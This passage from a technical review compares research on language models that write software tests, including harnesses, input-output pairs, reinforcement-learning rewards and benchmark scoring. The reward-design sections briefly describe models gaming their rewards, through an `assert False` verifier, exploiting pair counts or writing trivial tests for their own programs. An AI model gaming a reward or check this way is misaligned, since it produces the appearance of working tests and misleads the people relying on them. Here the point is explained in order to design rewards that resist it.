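- Encoding a value and then decoding it should return the original.
- A fast version and a simple version should agree.
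- Applying some operations a second time should change nothing, as with sorting.

The agent should test only properties that the documentation, comments or calling code support. If it can't write a test that is both sound and complete, it should make the test sound. When a test fails, the agent works through a list of questions to decide whether it has found a bug or written a bad test.

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it reported 984 bugs. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 reports and judged 28 to be real bugs, of which 16 were worth reporting to the maintainers. The sample came from the 80% of reports that a model scored highest, so the share of real bugs among all 984 is probably lower. The reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases, which shows how hard it is to judge someone else's software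 from outside. Of the 21 reports that got full marks under a stricter scoring method, 18 were real bugs.

One of the bugs the maintainers fixed was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative ones because of rounding errors. Random functions are hard to test with input-output pairs, but a test can check the property that the result is never negative.

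The false alarms often came from properties that sounded obvious. The agent assumed that `LookupDict`, a class based on Python's dictionaries, would behave like a dictionary, but its maintainer had explained years earlier that it wasn't meant to. The agent also reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers said this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar, but agreed that it was confusing.

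### Ten large programs

Naziri and colleagues extended the Agentic-PBT prompt from Python libraries to databases, compilers, system software and engines that run language models, changing only 32 of its 290 lines. For the databases, compilers and system software, they also added a short piece of code that ran the program and returned its output. They usually used Claude Opus 5 as the model.

They sampled 500 of its tests and had other models label what each one mainly checked.

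| Main check | Share of tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One output against a condition or a value computed in the test | 54% | The times at which a scheduled job runs |
| Two related runs | 21% | Two ways of writing "weekly" in a schedule |
| Another implementation | 19% | A deep learning library against NumPy |
| A round trip | 3.5% | Encoding and then decoding |
| Only that nothing crashes | 1.5% | A valid input to a parser |

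The property was stated in the documentation for 78% of the tests and in the code for 14%. This should help the tests find bugs, because a property taken from the code is likely to describe whatever the code already does.

Some verifiers were quite elaborate. To test cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, the agent wrote 92 lines of Python that calculate when a job should run. It worked from the manual alone, which makes the code about as independent as a model-written reference program can be. The test compared the calculated times with cronie's own list. For a job set to run every second day of the week from Sunday, cronie's list included midnight on Monday, but the calculated times did not.

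Maintainers rejected only 3 of the 180 bug reports from these tests, but a model had filtered the failures and the researchers had checked every bug themselves before reporting it. In a separate run without this filtering, only 9 of 30 randomly chosen failures were real bugs. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 48%. A developer who uses these tests should expect to spend time on false alarms or have a model sort through the failures first.

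### Properties compared with specialised fuzzers

Compilers and databases already have fuzzers, which run them on huge numbers of generated inputs and mostly watch for crashes. Naziri and colleagues ran these fuzzers and the model-written tests for 12 hours each on 20 processor cores. On the compilers GCC and Clang and on PostgreSQL, the model's tests covered 73% to 85% as many branches as the best fuzzer. On PyTorch, a deep learning library, they covered more branches than either of its two fuzzers. The comparison on the first three programs favours the fuzzers because the model had written tests for only 30 features of each program.

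A fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes in the two compilers, and another called GrayC found 4. The model's tests also found 4, all of which the fuzzers had missed. A good fuzzer is the better tool if the goal is only to find crashes.

But in 156 of the 180 reported bugs, the program ran normally and returned the wrong result. When replacing text in an empty string, for example, the database ArangoDB returned null instead of an empty string. A fuzzer that only detects crashes would miss this bug. Naziri and colleagues suggest using a fuzzer to supply the inputs and a model to supply the properties, but they haven't tried it.

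### Behavior that a test cannot observe

A verifier can only check a program's observable behavior. The manual for cronie explains which lines of a schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but the program's output doesn't show how it classified each line. Because cronie accepts at most 1,000 settings, the agent tested a line by adding it to a file that already contained 1,000. An error meant that cronie had treated the line as a setting.

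This works only if the model knows about the limit. Naziri and colleagues suggest that the user could supply this knowledge in the prompt, or that developers could add code that exposes the program's internal decisions.

Tests can also miss bugs because they exclude some inputs. The PostgreSQL test discards every query that the database rejects, since a random query may be illegal, so it can't detect when the database wrongly rejects a legal one. In another case, the agent reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. A developer who kept only the test would have no record of the bug, so it is worth saving the agent's reports and a list of any inputs it excluded.

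## Pairs and harnesses compared after the same training

Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a model to write input-output pairs and another to write test harnesses, and gave both copies the same buggy programs to find out which format catches more bugs. They called the harness version HarnessLLM.

### Training on programs that are nearly right

Each training example has a task description, a buggy program and a reference program. Liu and colleagues took the tasks and reference programs from existing collections of programming problems, and kept only references that passed every test for their task. To get buggy programs, they had four small models attempt each task eight times. They kept attempts that passed the examples in the description but failed some other test. If a task had more than two of these, they kept the two that passed the most tests. This gave them 12,043 examples from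 7,748 tasks.

Both prompts ask for tests that uncover bugs and show the model the task and the program, so either writer could copy a mistake from the program into its tests. The pair prompt asks for 1 to 20 pairs. The harness prompt asks for one output verifier and up to five input generators, each using a different strategy and returning up to four inputs. It also suggests checking properties of the program's output, or comparing it with a brute-force solution's, when exact outputs are hard to predict.

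The training had two stages:

1. Qwen3-32B wrote six responses for each of 6,805 examples. Liu and colleagues ran the tests and kept the responses that the reference program passed and the buggy program failed. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, then learned to imitate 15,619 of them. The pair writer got the same amount of data as the harness writer.
2. The smaller model went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on all the examples. At each step it wrote eight responses per example, a script scored them, and the training made the better ones more likely.

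### What earns a reward

The script runs each response's tests on both programs and gives a reward of 1, 0.1 or 0. Applied to the buggy `largest_sum`, the rules work out as follows:

| Reward | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference passes and the buggy program fails | `[1, 2, 1]` → 3 |
| 0.1 | An input triggers the bug, but the reference fails | `[1, 2, 1]` → 4 |
| 0.1 | An input triggers the bug, but the buggy program passes | `[1, 2, 1]`, answer at least the largest element |
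| 0 | No input triggers the bug | `[1, 2, 3]` → 6 |
| 0 | An input crashes the reference | `[]` added to any of the above |

If the reference didn't have to pass, the model could earn the full reward every time by writing a harness whose verifier is just `assert False`, which fails every program. Under the actual rules, that harness earns at most 0.1.

The reward of 0.1 matters mostly on hard examples. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others for the same example. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one response in eight scores 0.1 and the rest score 0, that response gets the same boost as if it had scored 1. But if another response scores 1, the average rises to about 0.14, and the response with 0.1 falls below it. So the model learns to find triggering inputs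 first, and gets little credit for them alone once it can also write a good check.

A response loses most of its reward if even one expected output is wrong, which encourages the pair writer to write few pairs. By the end of training, it wrote an average of 1.96 pairs per response, although the prompt allowed up to 20.

The reward also depends on the reference program. *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out that a test passing on the reference is good evidence only if the reference meets the requirement and the test doesn't depend on the reference's incidental behavior. On a task with several correct answers, a test that accepts only the reference's answer can earn the full reward for rejecting another correct answer.

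### Untrained harnesses gain little

Liu and colleagues evaluated on five sets of buggy programs, with 76 to 141 programs in each. One set has 141 MBPP+ programs from the set of subtle bugs that Prasad and colleagues built. The other four are a "seen" and an "unseen" set for tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, and the same for tasks from the contest site Codeforces. The "seen" programs come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that also wrote some of the training programs, and the "unseen" ones come from Qwen3-14B, which wrote none of them.

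Each cell in the table shows two percentages, the first for pairs and the second for harnesses. Both are averages over eight responses per program.

| Test writer | Programs | Good input rate | Invalid test rate | True bug rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | MBPP+ | 56.4 / 78.7 | 10.1 / 11.9 | 49.3 / 68.6 |
| | LiveCodeBench, seen | 56.7 / 69.1 | 5.1 / 15.5 | 54.8 / 55.1 |
| | Codeforces, seen | 79.9 / 80.4 | 21.6 / 33.9 | 67.1 / 54.8 |
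| | LiveCodeBench, unseen | 25.0 / 36.8 | 8.3 / 20.4 | 23.0 / 22.4 |
| | Codeforces, unseen | 43.2 / 61.6 | 20.1 / 36.3 | 31.5 / 32.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | MBPP+ | 82.5 / 84.4 | 13.9 / 13.0 | 72.7 / 74.1 |
| | LiveCodeBench, seen | 68.4 / 79.1 | 9.9 / 9.5 | 65.1 / 69.9 |
| | Codeforces, seen | 89.8 / 91.8 | 21.0 / 19.1 | 72.2 / 74.4 |
| | LiveCodeBench, unseen | 37.0 / 51.1 | 15.9 / 17.7 | 33.3 / 37.2 |
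| | Codeforces, unseen | 53.0 / 67.3 | 36.2 / 26.8 | 32.4 / 37.9 |

Without training, Qwen3-32B triggered more bugs with harnesses than with pairs on every set, but it also wrote more invalid tests. Outside MBPP+, the extra invalid tests roughly cancelled out the gain or outweighed it. On the seen Codeforces programs, the bug-finding rate was 12 points lower with harnesses than with pairs.

Even the large gain on MBPP+ is partly due to how Liu and colleagues scored the untrained models. They counted only the first pair in each response but the first five inputs of each harness, because those settings seemed best overall. On MBPP+, counting three pairs would have raised the true bug rate for pairs from 49.3% to 59.0% and halved the gap. On Codeforces, counting more pairs lowered the rate, from 67.1% with one pair to 39.5% with ten.

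### Training helps both formats

After the first stage, which trained the smaller model to imitate Qwen3-32B, it still found fewer bugs than Qwen3-32B on every set in both formats, and 47% of its harnesses for the seen Codeforces programs were invalid. Reinforcement learning reduced the invalid share to 19%.

After both stages, harnesses had a higher true bug rate than pairs on all five sets, by 1.4 to 5.5 points. The lead was largest on the unseen Codeforces programs, at 37.9% against 32.4%. But reinforcement learning mattered much more than the choice of format, having raised the true bug rate by 9 to 28 points in either one. The model trained to write pairs also beat the untrained model on every set, although the untrained model is eight times larger and could use harnesses.

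Most of the harnesses' lead came from better inputs. On the unseen LiveCodeBench programs, 51% of harnesses triggered the bug, compared with 37% of the responses with pairs. Harnesses lost much of this advantage because they more often triggered the bug without correctly reporting it (14% of responses, compared with 4% for pairs).

A harness that the reference passes can still accept a wrong output, but a pair can't. If the reference passes a pair whose input triggers the bug, the expected output is the reference's, and the buggy program must fail. For harnesses, the three rates give a minimum for how often the verifier accepted everything even though an input had triggered the bug:

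accepted wrong output ≥ good input rate − true bug rate − invalid test rate.

For the trained harnesses on the unseen Codeforces programs, this share is 67.3 − 37.9 − 26.8 = 2.6% of responses. The true share may be higher because some invalid harnesses had no triggering input.

### Inputs and checks that the trained model chose

Liu and colleagues compared the inputs for 214 tasks, using the same number of tests from each writer. On average, 77% of the harness inputs for a task were different from each other, compared with 49% for pairs. Harness inputs also varied more in length. If the paper's logarithms are natural, the longest input for a typical task was about 2.7 times as long as the shortest for pairs, and over 7,000 times as long for harnesses. More varied inputs don't necessarily find more bugs, though, because two random lists count as different even when they test the same thing.

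The model adapted its harnesses to the program being tested. If the program failed most of the task's own tests, the model more often wrote out fixed inputs, which are enough to expose an obvious bug. If the program passed most of them, the model more often used loops and random choice. The verifier more often contained a complete second solution on easy tasks, while on hard tasks the model used fixed expected outputs. A harness for a hard task can therefore be partly a set of input-output pairs written as code, with the same risk that an expected output is wrong. Even so, harnesses held up better than pairs as tasks got harder.

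The harness that Liu and colleagues print for the `largest_sum` task mixes these strategies. One generator returns only `[-5, -3]`, for which the verifier has a fixed answer. Another returns three random lists of negative numbers, and the verifier checks that the answer is the largest element, since adding a second negative number can only lower the sum. The harness always catches bug A, but it can't catch bug B because it never produces a list with a positive number.

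### One test or twenty

The two trained writers in the main experiment chose for themselves how many tests to write. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues controlled the number. They told one model to write a single pair and the other to write a single input generator with a verifier. To get more tests, they asked the pair writer for more responses, but simply ran the same generator again with new random seeds. These are the results for the unseen Codeforces programs, with pairs first and harnesses second:

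| Pairs, or runs of the generator | Good input rate | Invalid test rate | True bug rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.1 / 58.3 | 30.7 / 21.4 | 34.2 / 34.5 |
| 5 | 75.0 / 61.9 | 56.2 / 22.6 | 31.8 / 34.5 |
| 20 | 86.9 / 63.1 | 79.8 / 23.8 | 16.7 / 35.7 |

With one test, the formats are nearly tied, although a single generator could presumably return several inputs. With twenty, the pairs contain a triggering input far more often than the harness does, yet they find fewer than half as many bugs. The cause is wrong tests, since four out of five suites of twenty pairs contain at least one that the reference fails. Suites with only valid pairs caught the bug 83% of the time, though they probably belong to the easier tasks. On the seen Codeforces programs, all the suites of twenty triggered the bug, but 56% didn't count as finding it because they contained wrong tests.

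This is the decay that *p*<sup>*k*</sup> predicts for long suites, but it is slower than it would be if errors were independent. If each pair had a separate 30.7% chance of being invalid, 99.9% of suites of twenty would contain an invalid pair, not 80%. The errors must cluster on certain tasks. Harnesses avoid the decay because the same verifier can check any number of inputs. Twenty separately written harnesses would have accumulated errors as well.

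The size of the drop depends on the scoring rule, which counts all twenty pairs as invalid if any one is. On average, a set of twenty pairs contained about seven that correctly exposed the bug and six that were invalid. The share of programs for which at least one pair correctly exposed the bug must be between 34%, the rate for a single pair, and 87%, the rate for triggering inputs. So a developer who examines every failure separately could find more bugs with twenty pairs than with the harness, but would have to recognise the invalid pairs without a reference program.

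Running the generator more often didn't help much either. Twenty runs instead of one raised the true bug rate by 5.4 points on the unseen LiveCodeBench programs, by 2.7 on the seen ones, and by about a point or less on the other three sets. Some generators return fixed inputs, so running them again adds nothing, and a random generator with an unsuitable range will keep missing the same bug. On the unseen Codeforces programs, twenty runs of one generator reached 35.7%, compared with 37.9% in the main experiment, which allowed a free choice of several generators.

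On every set, pairs did best when the model wrote exactly one. When each format uses its best setting, harnesses still lead on all five sets, by 1.2 points on MBPP+, 6.0 and 8.6 on LiveCodeBench (seen and unseen), and 1.8 and 3.7 on Codeforces.

### Choosing the best of eight programs

Tests can also help choose among several programs for the same task. Liu and colleagues had a model write eight programs for each of 341 LiveCodeBench tasks, and had a trained test writer produce tests for each program. They then ran all the tests for a task on all eight programs and chose the one that passed the most. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct.

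| Tests per program | Format | Qwen3-4B's programs | Qwen3-14B's programs | Qwen3-32B's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one program, no selection) | | 52.6% | 60.2% | 63.5% |
| Model's choice | Pairs | 60.1% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| | Harness | 60.7% | 66.6% | 69.5% |
| One | Pairs | 60.4% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| | Harness | 60.7% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| Five | Pairs | 61.9% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| | Harness | 61.0% | 67.7% | 72.1% |

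Either kind of test was much better than none, and the format made little difference for the two weaker models that wrote programs. For Qwen3-32B's programs, harnesses did better than input-output pairs by 2 to 4 points, or 7 to 14 tasks. The tester had 4 billion parameters, but it improved the results of a model eight times its size.

Five pairs per program did better here than one, even though extra pairs had hurt the true bug rate. In a vote, a wrong expected output costs the correct program one point, and probably costs most of the other programs a point as well. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, worked out when this kind of selection is reliable. Let *α* be the share of tests that a correct program fails. Let *δ* be the share that a correct program passes and a given wrong program fails, taking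 the wrong program that is hardest to catch. With *N* programs and *K* independent tests,

P(choosing a wrong program) ≤ (*N* − 1) × exp(−*K*(*δ* − *α*)² / 2),

provided that *δ* is larger than *α* and at least one program is correct. More tests therefore help as long as they catch wrong programs more often than they fail correct ones.

The bound is loose. For eight programs and 40 tests, it limits the risk to 5% if *δ* exceeds *α* by 50 percentage points, but gives no useful limit if the difference is less than 31 points. It also assumes that the tests are independent, although a model's errors tend to occur together.

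### Results with a smaller Llama model

Liu and colleagues repeated the training with Llama3.2-3B, an older and weaker model from Meta. Pairs had higher true bug rates than harnesses on two of the first three sets, with 45.3% against 42.6% on MBPP+ and 32.8% against 29.9% on the seen Codeforces programs. Harnesses had a slightly higher rate on the seen LiveCodeBench programs (31.4% against 30.3%).

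This model was good at finding inputs that trigger bugs but bad at writing verifiers. On the seen LiveCodeBench programs, 76.5% of its harnesses triggered the bug, but fewer than half of those reported it correctly. By the inequality above, at least 11% of all its harnesses for these programs accepted the wrong output.

On the unseen programs, harnesses found about twice as many bugs as pairs, 17.7% against 8.3% on LiveCodeBench and 21.6% against 10.1% on Codeforces. Liu and colleagues think the pair writer overfits to the kinds of bug it saw in training. Overfitting may be part of the reason, but the unseen programs also come from a stronger model and have subtler bugs, which may hurt pairs more than harnesses. The untrained Qwen3-32B, which had no training bugs to overfit to, also found less than half as many bugs with pairs on the unseen sets as on the seen ones.

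### How certain the lead is

The 5.5-point lead on the unseen Codeforces programs is a difference of fewer than five of the 84 programs. With so few programs, a rate of 38% has a standard error of around 5 points. The error in the difference is probably smaller, because both formats faced the same programs and each figure averages eight responses, but Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Harnesses led on all five sets, which is reassuring. However, all five results came from a single pair of trained models, so a lucky training run could have affected them all.

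The large difference with twenty tests is much less likely to be due to chance, because it appears on every set and has a clear explanation. The claim that harnesses work better for long suites therefore has stronger support than the claim that they find more bugs when each writer chooses its own number of tests.

The experiments cover short Python programs, mostly from contests, whose descriptions specify the exact input and output formats. A harness for a web service or a database would need more code to set up each test, and its properties might be harder to state. Every program in the training and main evaluation had a bug, so the results don't show how often either writer would raise a false alarm on a correct program. A model trained only on faulty programs may report bugs too readily.

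### Earlier and later trained writers of pairs

Prasad and colleagues had already trained models to write pairs with UTGen, a method that uses only fine-tuning. They took tasks with correct solutions and had a model introduce errors into the solutions and propose inputs. They kept the inputs for which the correct and faulty versions gave different outputs, and used the correct solution's output as the expected output. The model also wrote an explanation of how to get from each input to its expected output, and learned to give such an explanation before its answer.

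Asking the untrained Qwen2.5 7B to break a faulty program had lowered its share of correct outputs from 57% to 41%. With UTGen, Prasad and colleagues raised that share to 58% and kept the gain in inputs that trigger the fault. The share of pairs with both a triggering input and the correct output rose from 15% to 20% for the 7B model and from 29% to 35% for the 32B model.

Liu and colleagues list that 35% next to their own pair writer's 72.7% on MBPP+, but the two figures are not comparable. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to add rules about legal inputs to the task descriptions and to adapt the reference programs, and kept only 141 of the 170 tasks. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got 29% with the untrained Qwen3-32B on all 170 original tasks, while Liu and colleagues got 49% with it on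 their version. Differences in the tasks and set-up can therefore change the same model's score by 20 points.

Reinforcement learning seems to work better than fine-tuning alone. *ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 911 buggy programs. UTGen's fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model wrote a pair with an input that triggered the bug and the right output 16% of the time, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning did so 34% of the time. This rose to 37% when another model kept supplying new wrong programs that passed the current tests.

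Li and colleagues also tried different rewards, and their results show why it is hard to improve pairs by improving the inputs. When they gave a separate reward for inputs that triggered the bug, 63% of inputs did so, but only 45% of the expected outputs were right. When they rewarded only pairs with both a triggering input and a right output, 48% of inputs triggered the bug and 68% of expected outputs were right. Either way, about 30% of pairs had both.

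Gan and colleagues tackled the same problem with SCALF, a training method that treats a triggering input with a wrong output as a near miss. SCALF runs the reference program on that input and shows the model the right output, so that the model can learn to derive it. It also scores each step of the model's reasoning separately. On the 170 MBPP+ tasks, their 7-billion-parameter model wrote a pair with both parts right 31% of the time, compared with 28% for ATGen and 21% for UTGen.

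Even after this training, expected outputs for bug-triggering inputs are still the weak point. On a set of contest tasks, 87% of the SCALF model's expected outputs were right overall. The published rates imply that over 99% were right when the input didn't trigger the bug, but only 70% when it did. The gap was also large on a second set of contest tasks (74% and 46%), but small on MBPP+ (80% and 77%).

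A weak model may earn almost no reward at first if only a perfect test counts. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning the model first and giving a reward of 0.1 for good inputs. Xu and colleagues began by rewarding any pair that the reference passed, unless the model had copied it from the task description. Once about 75% of pairs met this standard, they also required that a given wrong program fail the pair. They had the model write one pair per response because they expected it to exploit any reward based on the number or share of correct pairs.

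*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write tests and another to write programs. The test writer must give exactly five input-output pairs per response, partly to stop it from settling on a single pair. It earns rewards for valid tests and for tests that the programs fail, while the program writer earns rewards for passing the tests. If an expected output is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference program's output before running the test. Using two models matters because a single model that writes both programs and tests can earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee) also trains a test writer and a program writer against each other.

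None of the 2026 experiments by Gan, Xu, Wang and their colleagues includes a harness writer, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between the formats. Like HarnessLLM, all three need a reference program during training, although the finished test writer can work without one. Some methods that appear to avoid this requirement still rely on known answers. *LLM-Based Test Generation* gives the example of CURE, which trains a program writer and a test writer together. CURE's main setting uses no reference programs, but it uses tests already known to be correct to decide which programs are right.

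## Comparing methods without special training

Most people who have a model write tests use an existing model without training it first. They choose a method, meaning a prompt and perhaps some code that runs generators or works out expected outputs. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* compares five such methods on the TC-Bench benchmark. The best generators caught more than twice as many wrong programs as input-output pairs the model wrote directly, but mostly because a correct program supplied the generators' expected outputs.

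### Why a large pool of wrong programs inflates scores

A common way to score a set of tests is to collect many wrong programs for a task and count how many the tests catch. But a few easy mistakes can make up most of the pool. Suppose 100 people get `largest_sum` wrong. Ninety of their programs have only bug A, nine have both bugs, and one has only bug B. The single pair `[-5, -3] -> -3` catches 99% of the wrong programs, although it can't detect bug B.

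The TC-Bench researchers remove this repetition with a table for each task. Each row is a wrong program and each column is one of the contest's official tests. A 1 means that the program fails the test. This is their own small example:

| | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Programs w2 and w3 fail the same tests, so one of them is enough. None of the rows w1, w2 and w4 equals a sum or difference of multiples of the other two. The rank of the table is the size of the largest set of rows with this property, which is 3 here. The researchers use the rank as a count of distinct error patterns.

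The rank also limits how many tests a task needs. Column t3 is the sum of t1 and t2, so a program that fails t3 must also fail t1 or t2. The tests t1, t2 and t4 therefore catch everything that all four catch. In general, a table of rank *R* contains *R* tests that catch every program in it. Sometimes fewer are enough: here t3 and t4 catch all four programs, though w1 and w2 get the same results on both tests.

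Among the 100 wrong versions of `largest_sum`, a program with only bug A has the row (1, 0) for the tests `[-5, -3]` and `[1, 2, 1]`. A program with only bug B has (0, 1), and one with both bugs has (1, 1), which is the sum of the other two rows. The rank is 2, and any two of the three rows could represent the pool, but the choice affects the scores. If the two programs chosen were the one with only bug A and the one with both bugs, the pair `[-5, -3] -> -3` would score 100%.

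The researchers therefore look for the representatives that overlap least. They measure the overlap of two programs as the number of tests that both fail, divided by the number that at least one fails. A program with only bug A and a program with only bug B have an overlap of 0, while each has an overlap of 1/2 with the program that has both bugs. Using the two single-bug programs as representatives lowers the pair's score from 99% to 50%.

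### From two million submissions to 9,347 wrong programs

The researchers started with 2.2 million submissions to 3,321 contest problems. They kept the C++ programs that the contest had marked as giving wrong answers, except those that failed more than 80% of the official tests. They also dropped tasks with a rank below 5 and tasks where a single test caught every wrong program. An exact search for the least overlapping set of programs would take too long, so their algorithm starts with a random set and keeps swapping programs as long as the overlap falls. The final benchmark has 877 tasks and 9,347 wrong programs, or about 11 per task.

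On a sample of 100 tasks, the researchers compared this selection with other ways of choosing wrong programs. Tests written using a correct program caught nearly 100% of the full pool, but only just over half of the TC-Bench programs. A random sample of 20 wrong programs per task gave about the same scores as the full pool, because it contains the same repetition. The best model's score of 95.7% on TestCase-Eval, which also sampled wrong submissions, is probably inflated for the same reason.

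TC-Bench scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately removed the wrong programs that were easiest to catch. A method that scores 60% should therefore miss fewer than 40% of ordinary bugs.

### Five ways to get inputs and outputs

The methods differ in where the inputs come from and in who supplies the expected outputs:

- **CRUX:** the model writes inputs and outputs directly.
- **PSEUDO:** the model writes inputs and ten programs for the task, and the most common output becomes the expected one.
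- **ALGO:** the model writes input generators and a single brute-force solution, which supplies the outputs.
- **LCB:** the model writes several generators for random inputs and edge cases, and a correct program supplies the outputs.
- **HT:** this is similar to LCB, with an input validator added.

ALGO is the closest of the five methods to the small harness for `largest_sum`. None of the five checks properties, and TC-Bench excludes tasks with several right answers, where properties are most useful. The TC-Bench results therefore don't measure what a property-based verifier would add.

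The researchers count a test as valid if all eight correct programs they selected for the task pass it. They report two measures, both averaged over the tasks. The valid share is the proportion of a task's tests that are valid. The excluded share is the proportion of a task's wrong programs that fail at least one valid test.

These measures exclude bad tests and still count the rest, so they penalize long suites less than the true bug rate in the HarnessLLM experiments, where one wrong expected output invalidated a whole response. But correct programs are again needed to identify the bad tests.

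The table shows the excluded share for each model, with the average valid share in the last row. The models are from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

| Model | CRUX | PSEUDO | ALGO | LCB | HT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 20% | 22% | 52% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 19% | 21% | 19% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 12% | 29% | 59% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31% | 2% | 30% | 46% | 31% |
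| Qwen-Coder-Plus | 32% | 33% | 33% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27% | 24% | 58% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 36% | 31% | 62% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 34% | 14% | 35% | 62% | 60% |
| Average excluded | 25% | 21% | 28% | 57% | 48% |
| Average valid | 31% | 35% | 27% | 64% | 64% |

(The 2% for Qwen3-235B is unreliable, because the service that ran the model often returned empty or poor responses.)

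### Most of the gain comes from the correct program

LCB excluded 57% of the wrong programs and directly written pairs excluded 25%, a difference of 32 points. This doesn't show that generators are far better than pairs, because ALGO also uses generators and beat direct pairs by only 3 points on average, and on only five of the eight models. The other 29 points separate ALGO from LCB, and the main difference between those two methods is that LCB has a correct program.

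The researchers also tested four smaller Qwen models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and ALGO did worse than direct pairs with all four. Its excluded share averaged 9%, against 19% for CRUX. These models probably couldn't write a correct brute-force solution often enough, and a faulty one can spoil every test for a task. With LCB, the same four models excluded between 42% and 54%. So a 7-billion-parameter model with a correct program did better than Claude Sonnet 4 with any method that lacked one.

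Even with a correct program, more than a third of LCB's tests failed the validity check, presumably because inputs were illegal or correct programs ran out of time. In one task, every input had to be a particular kind of connected graph, and no method produced any valid tests. Some generators also crashed because they tried to build inputs too large for memory.

A high share of valid tests does not mean that the tests are useful, because a model can keep that share high by writing easy tests. With DeepSeek V3, 38% of the direct pairs were valid, but they excluded only 17% of the wrong programs. ALGO excluded 29% of the wrong programs, although only 28% of its tests were valid.

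### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

A fair test of generators would also use a correct program for direct pairs, so that the model writes the inputs directly and the program supplies the outputs. TC-Bench doesn't include this method, so nobody can exactly separate the effect of the inputs from that of the outputs.

The methods also differ in how many valid tests they end up with. LCB has about twice as many as CRUX for the same number of attempts, and more valid tests mean more chances to catch a wrong program. If valid tests caught bugs independently, direct pairs with LCB's valid share would exclude about

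1 − (1 − 0.25)<sup>64/31</sup> ≈ 45%

of the wrong programs. The same calculation gives 54% for ALGO, close to LCB's actual 57%. It is only a rough estimate, because valid tests tend to cluster on the tasks that a model understands. Still, it suggests that generators do find somewhat better inputs, and that wrong expected outputs hide most of this benefit when no correct program is available.

The prompts also differ. HT has an input validator that LCB lacks, yet it did worse with seven of the eight models. The researchers attribute this to HT's prompt, which lets the model skip the edge-case generator and includes simpler examples. If details like these can make a difference of 10 points on average, they could also explain part of the gap between ALGO and LCB.

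The researchers say that PSEUDO often beats ALGO because it takes a vote among ten programs instead of relying on one, but in their table PSEUDO beats ALGO for only three of the eight models. Asking for programs and tests together may confuse some models. DeepSeek's R1 wrote a solution instead of test cases in 60% of its PSEUDO responses and 74% of its CRUX responses, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

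Each task was allowed a number of tests based on its rank, and limits of up to five times that number were also tried. Going from one to two times the rank helped most, and the gains then began to shrink. The order of the methods hardly changed, so the advantage of having a correct program doesn't depend on the size of the suite.

Crashes and timeouts never contributed more than 5 percentage points to any excluded share. The researchers suggest that inputs exposing such failures may be harder to write. But they had kept only programs that the contest marked as giving wrong answers, so there were probably few crashes and timeouts to find.

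In one case study, even good tests missed two wrong programs. The task is to report the largest and smallest values in a window that slides along a list of up to a million numbers. The selection had cut 96 wrong programs to 8, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning, using LCB, wrote 40 tests that caught six of the eight. The other two store their intermediate results in tables that are too small. The researchers say that exposing these bugs takes a long window on a steadily rising or falling list. Judging by the published code, though, the programs should fail on almost any list once the window exceeds about 262,000 elements for one and 524,000 for the other. The tests included large random lists, so they probably lacked a long enough window.

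### Catching every wrong program for a task

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared direct pairs with generators, using DeepSeek V3 and two Qwen2.5 models. They used a larger dataset, TCGBench, which has 1,840 recent contest problems and about 37 wrong human submissions for each.

A stricter measure is the share of tasks for which the tests catch every known wrong program. With 50 tests per task on problems from the contest site AtCoder, direct input-output pairs did this for 11.3% of tasks, and random inputs with outputs from a correct program did it for 23.4%. Simple hints taken from human solutions, such as boundary values to try, raised these figures to 15.1% and 28.0%. Like the comparison between CRUX and LCB, this one is flawed because only the random-input method used a correct program.

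Ma and colleagues also found that, on older AtCoder problems, for which the official tests are public, models' solutions did much better on tests written by the same model than on the official ones. This is probably both because a model sometimes makes the same mistake in its program and its tests, and because the tests it wrote were too easy.

A second experiment on 270 newer problems gives a better idea of how much the inputs matter, because four of the five methods in the table had a correct program. All of them used DeepSeek V3 and up to 50 tests per task.

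| Method | Correct program supplies outputs? | Wrong programs caught | Tasks with every wrong program caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestChain: the model produces inputs and outputs | no | 68% | 12% |
| EvalPlus: alters existing inputs | yes | 71% | 15% |
| Random inputs from generators | yes | 81% | 17% |
| SAGA, using correct human solutions | yes | 88% | 26% |
| SAGA, also using wrong submissions | yes | 91% | 33% |

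SAGA is Ma and colleagues' own method. The model reads ten correct human solutions to work out which limits and special cases they handle, then writes code that generates inputs to test those limits and cases. In the full version, it also compares each wrong submission with the same person's later correction.

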